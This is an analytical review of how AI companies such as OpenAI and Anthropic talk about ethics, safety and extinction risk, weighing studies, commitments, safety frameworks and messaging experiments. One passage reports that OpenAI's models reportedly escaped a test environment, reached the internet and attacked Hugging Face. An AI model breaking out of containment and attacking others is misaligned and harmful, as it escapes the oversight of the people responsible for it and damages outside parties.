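The best cited evidence of a company presenting itself as indispensable is OpenAI's Charter, which says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This makes building the technology a condition of having a say in its safety, which would disqualify most critics.

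### Counting words on OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 (3.8%). In 2024 OpenAI used such words seven times, "safe" and "safety" 687 times, and "risk" 386 times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer, and used the word only in his former job title at Uber.

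OpenAI wrote somewhat differently for specialists. Of 180 research publications, some written with outside academics, 17% mentioned ethics. On its website, OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

The counts can't be understood without reading the articles. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly in articles about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and a "policy" is its rule for choosing its next action. The totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so the growth in "safety" may partly reflect an increase in published text. Publishing volume can't explain the gap between "safety" and "ethics" in the same year.

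Wilfley and colleagues conclude that their results show significant ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Their counts don't show this, because they did not examine OpenAI's conduct. The term also fits OpenAI poorly because the company hardly mentions ethics. The study does show that OpenAI usually talks to the public about safety and risk, which may leave less room for questions about fairness and who benefits.

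### Two essays about the future

A sociotechnical imaginary is a publicly shared picture of a desirable or feared future that guides decisions about a technology. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare how governments presented technologies such as nuclear power, which the United States promoted under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". Unlike a simple expectation, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live.

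In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies the idea to AI companies by comparing two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's roughly 1,000-word "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's far longer "Machines of Loving Grace". Barkett argues that both use the same four rhetorical operations.

In "self-exemption", an author criticises AI hype and then engages in it. Amodei complained of AI leaders who see themselves as "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicted the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman conceded that the future would not be "an entirely positive story", but called the upside "tremendous" in the same sentence. This could be ordinary hedging, so Barkett sensibly proposes checking whether the later claims become smaller or less certain, as they would after a real hedge. Amodei's complaint fails this test because it does not make his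 predictions more modest.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AI as the next stage of history, as if nobody had chosen to build it. Altman described history as moving from the Stone Age to the Industrial Age to "the path to the Intelligence Age", and summed up decades of research as "deep learning worked". That phrase leaves out the companies and investors who bet on deep learning, though it is not a passive construction, as Barkett calls it.

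Amodei's version is weaker evidence. He wrote that AI could hasten the spread of democracy and the rule of law because "this is where humanity was already headed", but he prefaced this with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Elsewhere in the essay, he warned that authoritarian governments could use AI against democracy.

Barkett's third operation is "qualified acknowledgment", in which the author admits a problem and quickly explains why it will not spoil the outcome. Altman wrote that most jobs would change slowly and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the need for data, before making his tenfold prediction for biology. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes the prediction look carefully calculated. By Barkett's own test, though, the list is a real hedge,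 because Amodei chose tenfold over a hundredfold due to these limits, although he didn't rule out more.

Finally, in "implicit indispensability", the author makes his company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors, and Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice. Both authors use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the people building AI. A reader can therefore conclude that humanity is developing the technology, when a few companies are.

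Barkett argues that rivals with such different cultures and leaders would not write so similarly unless their position in the industry pushed them to. Two essays are little evidence for that, especially as both authors set out to describe AI's benefits. Other essays by company leaders fit the pattern less well. Zuckerberg's openly promoted a product, and Amodei's 2026 essay was mostly about danger. Barkett limits the claim to companies in the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic, but adds that there are no others, so the claim cannot be tested on a third company.

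### What became of ethics principles

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaigners published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of them, including OpenAI's Charter and Google's 2018 principles. Companies issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18. None came from a national body in Africa or South America.

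| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

The agreement was partly in wording only. For some organisations transparency meant publishing source code, and for others it meant disclosing that they used AI at all. The principles could also conflict. Engineers may need more personal data from minority groups to make a system fair, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data. Most of the guidelines did not state which principle should take priority.

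Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents "rarely defined" responsibility and accountability. Some held developers responsible, and others named designers, institutions or the whole industry. Most of the 84 documents came from governments, professional societies, non-profits and other bodies rather than individual companies, so they provide part of the comparison missing from the CHI study. Vagueness about accountability is therefore at least partly a habit of people who write principles, though companies may benefit from it more than others do.

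The subject of these documents has changed since then. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) describes a review of 22 earlier guidelines, which found that they did not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, which is almost entirely about AGI, was unusual for its time. By 2025, all three companies in the CHI study were writing about catastrophic risks.

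It is unclear how much the principles changed the way companies build AI. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats a 2019 judgement that there was little evidence they affected the design of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, is a little more encouraging. Before about 2022, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work. Later studies more often found specialised jobs, regular testing for bias and better records. But staff still lacked training and support, and some companies made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

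Most of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers. Deng and colleagues found 106 studies based on interviews and only two controlled experiments. Their review covered many kinds of company, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic specifically.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether AI principles affect what people do at work. They interviewed 25 product managers, who plan products and coordinate the teams that build them, and surveyed 303 people in that and related jobs. People whose employers had AI principles reported more responsible practices. Their odds of protecting data privacy were about 1.8 times those of people in workplaces with no principles, policies or similar support, and their odds of taking training in responsible AI were about seven times as high.

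An odds ratio of seven can correspond to a much smaller difference in likelihood. If 20% of people whose employers had no ethics principles took the training, the ratio would mean that about 64% of those whose employers had them did, roughly three times the share. The survey also doesn't show that the principles caused the difference, since an employer that cares about ethics might both publish principles and pay for training.

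The interviews suggest why companies often fail to act on their principles. One manager said he trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. If each team assumes that another has checked, it's possible that none has, even at a company that published its principles in good faith.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) objects to the idea of a gap between principles and practice, because people work out what a principle means partly by trying to apply it. An engineer learns little from "be fair" until she has to decide whether a hiring tool should accept equal shares of men and women or be wrong equally often about each. This makes vagueness easier to forgive when principles are new, but it is a poor excuse for a company that has been applying the same ones for years.

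### Urgent risks and shared responsibility

Companies may describe AI's risks as urgent because the risks are urgent. Anthropic, for example, had strong evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. De and colleagues did not check whether the risks described in the documents they studied were real, so they could have given a sober warning and an exaggerated one the same code. Telling the two apart would require evidence from outside the document, such as independent tests of the model.

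It may also be true that responsibility for AI is shared. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails to pensioners. The developer could have trained the model to refuse, the email provider could have blocked the messages, and the police could have caught him earlier. Road safety also depends on carmakers, drivers and highway authorities, yet courts and insurers can usually decide who pays after a crash. People can share the work of preventing harm and still have clear rules about who answers for it. The critics are right on this point, because the companies wrote much more about prevention than about what they would owe someone they had harmed.

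Researchers could measure how much of this language is unique to companies by coding documents from groups that don't sell AI products, such as government testers, university researchers and safety campaigners. If those groups also described the risks as urgent and safety work as never finished, commercial interest would be a less convincing explanation for the language.

### Motives and readers

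Devereux and co-authors at the University of Limerick argue that researchers should give equal attention to how people produce a text, what it contains and how audiences receive it. Discourse analysis mainly covers the content. Two executives might use the same sentence to say their companies can't make AI safe alone, one because he believes it and the other because a lawyer suggested it.

Evidence of motive has to come from outside the company's public texts, such as from internal emails, lobbying records or decisions that cost the company money. Media scholars often combine methods for this reason. *Critical discourse analysis and media studies* explains that they may use discourse analysis to study the texts and political economy, the study of ownership, money and power, to explain how organisations produce them. Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability may support a company's valuation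 and that humanitarian language may help it with regulators, but considers this only part of the explanation. Readers can't tell from the two essays how large a part it is.

The studies can't show how readers responded to the texts. Barkett says so, but De and colleagues are less careful and write that corporate communication is "shaping public expectations", although they didn't study the public. Someone who reads OpenAI's promise to humanity might be reassured by it, dismiss it or forget it. De and colleagues recommend surveys and controlled experiments to find out how people respond.

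## Are the companies' warnings sincere, strategic or both?

A company that says its product might kill everyone seems to be acting against its own interests, so many critics suspect that it gains something from the warning. They suggest that the warning might advertise the product's power, distract people from harm that AI already does, or bring in regulation that keeps rivals out. Critics often combine these three explanations, but each predicts different behaviour. For example, a company trying to avoid regulation has little reason to ask for it.

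### Warnings as advertising

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence justifies enormous valuations for companies that have not shown they can cover their costs. If a company is building the last invention people will ever need, investors may stop asking about ordinary profits. O'Sullivan thinks this explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI.

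Microsoft had a simpler reason, which O'Sullivan also mentions. It uses OpenAI's models in many of its own products. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) also rejects the idea that the warnings are meant to attract customers. The reasoning behind that idea is that an AI clever enough to kill all humans must be clever enough to help run a business.

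If warnings are advertising, companies would be expected to warn less once they have the money they need. Sam Altman's record fits this. In 2015 he predicted the end of the world, but added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By late 2024, when Fox News asked him about AI telling humans they were no longer in charge, he said that things didn't seem to be heading that way. One reader of The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about the AI industry, thought Altman seemed to have used the fear of extinction to win support and dropped it when it became inconvenient. The journalist replied that Altman probably believed what he said in 2015. Altman may also have found ChatGPT's behaviour reassuring, or started following legal advice.

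This explanation fits Dario Amodei less well. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was ahead of its competitors, yet his warnings had grown stronger. However, the company was also about to sell shares, so a determined sceptic could still call the warnings advertising.

### Warnings as distraction

In December 1953, American cigarette executives met and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention to possible future catastrophes and away from the harm their products do now. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, published the article on its website in April.

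Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission document from 2021 listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

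The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the moratorium letter and gave politicians their own reason to think about more powerful AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also did not sign that letter, so they broke no promise by continuing their work. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks the executives probably noticed that talk of extinction worked and kept using it. This is more plausible than a plot, but it would be very hard for outsiders to tell whether executives repeat the warnings because they work or because they believe them.

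O'Sullivan makes the same charge with different examples. He points to Amazon warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their breaks, and to the moderators who view images of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He says governments now aim their most forceful rules at hypothetical future systems. For example, he cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits.

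That example partly undermines O'Sullivan's argument, because those duties fell on the companies that had been giving the warnings. If they hoped to escape regulation, the warnings backfired, at least until the order's repeal. O'Sullivan could reply that warehouse workers still got very little from the order.

The distraction argument also predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. Experiments can test this, but neither writer cites one.

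### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies. Suppose a new law requires a safety audit that costs $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The big company might welcome the law whatever its leaders thought about safety.

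Alexander considers this the most popular of the three explanations. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) gives a libertarian version, in which fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. Yann LeCun has been one of the loudest voices claiming that AI companies spread fear to capture regulators.

If the claim is right, leading companies should support binding rules. Altman did ask senators for licensing in 2023. But the next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it. The Obsolete Newsletter takes this as a sign that most of the industry does not want regulation, whatever it has said. The law that California passed in 2025 applies only to developers of very large models, so it would do little to shut out small start-ups,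 though it could still burden a rival trying to catch up.

Anthropic fits the capture argument better than OpenAI does, because it has asked the government to require testing that it already carries out. But leaders who sincerely believed that testing prevented disasters would also test their own models and want competitors to have to do the same. Support for rules that would burden a company more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. Amodei's request in June 2026 that the government be able to block dangerous models comes close, since Anthropic's models are among the most capable.

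### Did the leaders worry before they had companies?

Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks all three explanations are clearly false. He argues that independent experts are just as worried as company staff, that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

As evidence of independent experts' views, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, and that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders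 are "just as concerned", because Alexander does not compare their answers with those of company staff.

He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after 2023, when, as Alexander notes, he left Google to speak about the danger. LeCun, who runs an AI company valued at $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

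Warnings are harder to explain as advertising when the people making them gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, expected Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. A new salary might soften such a loss, but it wouldn't give someone a reason to accept it.

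Karpf, who studies politics and technology, raises a better objection. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is a central figure. If people learned their views from the same essays and friends, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately. This objection weakens the evidence from resignations more than the evidence from a survey of 1,580 conference authors.

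To show that company leaders have been consistent, Alexander points to a conversation about strategy at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, on 27 October 2013. Amodei was then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, with no AI company to promote. The record supports part of Alexander's claim. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements that every participant had approved, and in it Amodei is often the sceptic:

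- Yudkowsky described an AI that someone had told to maximise smiling faces, and which filled the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, found this class of failure implausible.
- They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. Yudkowsky expected its workings to be opaque at first.
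- Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

The edited transcript that MIRI released is similar. Amodei noted that nobody could fully understand how some perception systems classified their inputs, but he doubted that an AI using such methods "would necessarily be dangerous". When Yudkowsky said that an error in a machine's ability to modify itself could distort its purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly."

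So in 2013 Amodei took the subject seriously enough to debate it at length, when he had no commercial interest in it. But he was not yet giving the warnings he gave in 2026. He has become more worried since, perhaps because AI improved so much, although by 2026 he also had a company that benefited from a reputation for caution.

Alexander's evidence from 2017 is more convincing. Amodei was then working at OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano made up the technical safety team. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. According to *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs could form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg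 Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Amodei's September 2026 proposal that companies slow down together closely resembles that plan, so he didn't invent the idea to help Anthropic sell shares. Altman's record from before OpenAI is weaker evidence against self-interest, because he proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk three months after his 2015 blog post about the danger.

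Alexander is partly right that the alleged plots would be foolish. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and he sees cunning in the AI companies' opposite approach. But nuclear executives had good reason to reassure people, because frightened neighbours oppose power stations. By 2026 some AI executives privately feared a movement to ban their products. Still, companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a warning that hurts the industry might help a company that presents itself as the careful one. O'Sullivan makes this argument about Anthropic, which has raised billions as the "safety-focused" alternative.

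### The richest companies mostly play the risk down

In December 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time. If warnings about extinction were good for business, the biggest technology companies should give plenty of them.

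The others were mostly reassuring or silent. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Andy Jassy, its chief executive, did not mention extinction when he wrote to shareholders about AI in April 2024. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction in a television interview, called for regulation but did not answer the question. Google's Sundar Pichai was a partial exception, telling *60 Minutes* in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

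Zuckerberg's private behaviour is more revealing than these public remarks. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. He didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by developing AI. So at least one executive with a lot of money at stake thought the warnings were bad for business.

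But these companies could already point to large profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to pay for technology that did not yet exist. The advertising argument might be true of start-ups but not of Apple. It's much harder to apply to Musk, who was already rich from other businesses when he began warning about AI.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups, wanting AI to remain unregulated, have promoted the accusation that warnings about it are a corporate plot. He accepts that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI, and that these groups deserve scepticism too.

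### Belief, accuracy and self-interest

A surgeon who tells a patient to have an operation may believe in it, may earn money from it, and may be right or wrong that it will help. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others, since greedy and selfless surgeons can both be right or wrong. The patient would look at the surgeon's record to judge his honesty, at his fees to see what he gains, and at trials of the operation to see whether it works.

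Assessing warnings about AI takes three kinds of evidence. Old conversations and personal sacrifices can help show whether an executive is sincere, and share sales and lobbying can help show self-interest. The third kind is evidence of how AI systems behave and how well people can restrain them. Whether AI could escape human control depends on these facts, not on an executive's motives. The Obsolete Newsletter similarly says that conflicts of interest alone do not discredit a warning.

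Karpf thinks people inside the companies sincerely believe that superintelligence is near and might end humanity. He also thinks they are wrong, and that their warnings produce free publicity whether they intend it or not. His argument that they are wrong is much less developed than his argument about their interests. He describes them as ideologues from a closed community, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't refute them.

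In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this view to Amodei, whose concern he calls genuine but second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei had proposed outside evaluation of every leading developer, common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks these proposals could all be good in principle, but that their details favour Anthropic and that its leaders would abandon the proposals if they got in the way.

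Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government can punish them if they don't. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If an evaluator earned $80,000 for similar work at the next desk, she would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's own backers paid her a matching salary, she would depend on them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's failure as the auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

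The comparison works even if every executive is honest, since it is about how money affects a watchdog over time. Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because three months earlier Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI, so he would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres and wait for its financial bubble to burst. That leaves few people to check the companies in the meantime.

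Amodei's warnings seem both sincere and strategic. He was concerned about competition between AI companies before Anthropic was founded, and the remedies he prefers are acceptable to Anthropic. Altman's motives are harder to judge because his warnings have changed along with his company's needs.

### What the companies did with their promises

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing need evidence of conduct as well as words. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's caution "safety theatre" and says that safety teams give companies "moral cover" for rapid development. As evidence, he cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that it was "never about saving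 humanity". The episode shows that the board could not restrain Altman when investors and staff disagreed, but employees may have backed him for many reasons, including loyalty, their shares and anger at the board.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic test. It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024.

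Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They looked for answers in material each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if the researchers found nothing.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The rest of the top six (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all scored at least 60%. The companies whose leaders warn about extinction did fairly well, but so did Meta and Amazon, whose leaders mostly dismiss that risk.

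The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A company that scored 1 might have done the same thing without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep each promise and what they changed because of it.

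The original wording gave companies another way to avoid the commitments. The first seven signatories promised to apply them to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any others then available, so a company that never built such a model could have ignored most of the list without breaking its promise.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, scored these documents against 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

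Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Area | Median company | Company that copied every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
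| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

These percentages are low partly because the standard is high. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped write the standard. The comparison between companies is more useful, because it shows some had already adopted measures that others lacked. Anthropic, for example, was the only one to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk.

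Much of the wording in the companies' frameworks would be hard to enforce. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". Several judged their risks relative to their competitors', so all of them could lower their standards together. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. California's law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

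Stelling and colleagues found the plans for loss of control especially thin, with most companies describing research they hoped to do rather than precautions they would take. Loss of control is the danger that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have warned about most dramatically. The vague plans could come from leaders who don't mean their warnings, or from leaders who do but don't know how to solve the problem. The study assessed what companies wrote, so a company could behave much better or worse than its score.

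### OpenAI's safety staff

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly described disbanding the team as streamlining before a share sale.

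OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

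The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. Constantin thought no single team now had a view of all the risks, which would matter if a model combined several dangers, such as hacking skill and the ability to improve itself. A head of safety could still bring the work together. It would be more informative to know whether she can delay a release and whether she ever has.

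In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation had found a significant breach and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety warnings, CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported. Both sides have an interest in being believed, and an outside investigator would need to see the company's evidence to choose between their accounts.

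## Do messages about AI risk change what people believe?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Other researchers have surveyed the audience at a public lecture, compared campaign messages, and told some people that a chatbot was kind and others that the same chatbot was manipulative. Most of these studies measured people's answers within minutes of the message, so they provide little evidence about what people believed a month later.

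### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first and third experiments included only Americans, and half the people in the second were British.

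Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second read about immediate harms and a third about benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

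| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
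| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect.

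The headlines changed beliefs about extinction slightly. The rise of 0.28 points on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. There was no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as critics would predict. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce this, but its results are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, so a small distraction effect could exist. The effect might also differ between countries, since only the second experiment included British people.

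People rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi took this to mean that the public has a balanced view. But human extinction would be far worse than biased software, so some people were probably rating how much they disliked each outcome rather than how large its impact would be.

The experiments also can't fully separate the effect of reading about extinction from that of reading anything alarming about AI, because the control group read nothing. The latter effect might explain why the extinction headlines in the first experiment also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

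### What voters think and what lawmakers do

People can rate themselves as very worried about two things at once, but a parliament has a limited number of days. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends eight on systems that might escape human control, it has only two left for biased hiring software and everything else, even if voters are as worried about that software as they were before.

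Critics of the companies mostly have this kind of distraction in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their argument and lists four effects that talk of extinction would need to have for it to hold. It would have to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future systems. None of these effects requires ordinary readers to care less about present harms.

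Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first effect. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, though readers can judge the argument without relying on him. Testing the political claim would require different evidence, such as how committees spent their time and which research grants agencies approved before and after the 2023 warnings.

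### A book talk at Harvard

Headlines convey only a little of an argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard a much fuller one at a public lecture at Harvard University by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. His book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues, for example that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

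*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an audience who used their phones to answer the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

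That 20-point rise exaggerates the change. The average at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People chose from seven ranges, and the median is the midpoint of the range that the middle person chose. If the middle answer moves from 40–60% to 60–80%, the median rises by 20 points, even if most people's answers stay the same.

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If people had been equally likely to move either way, 29 or more would have moved up only about once in 17,000 tries, so something pushed the answers upwards that evening. People who said they had known little about the subject moved most.

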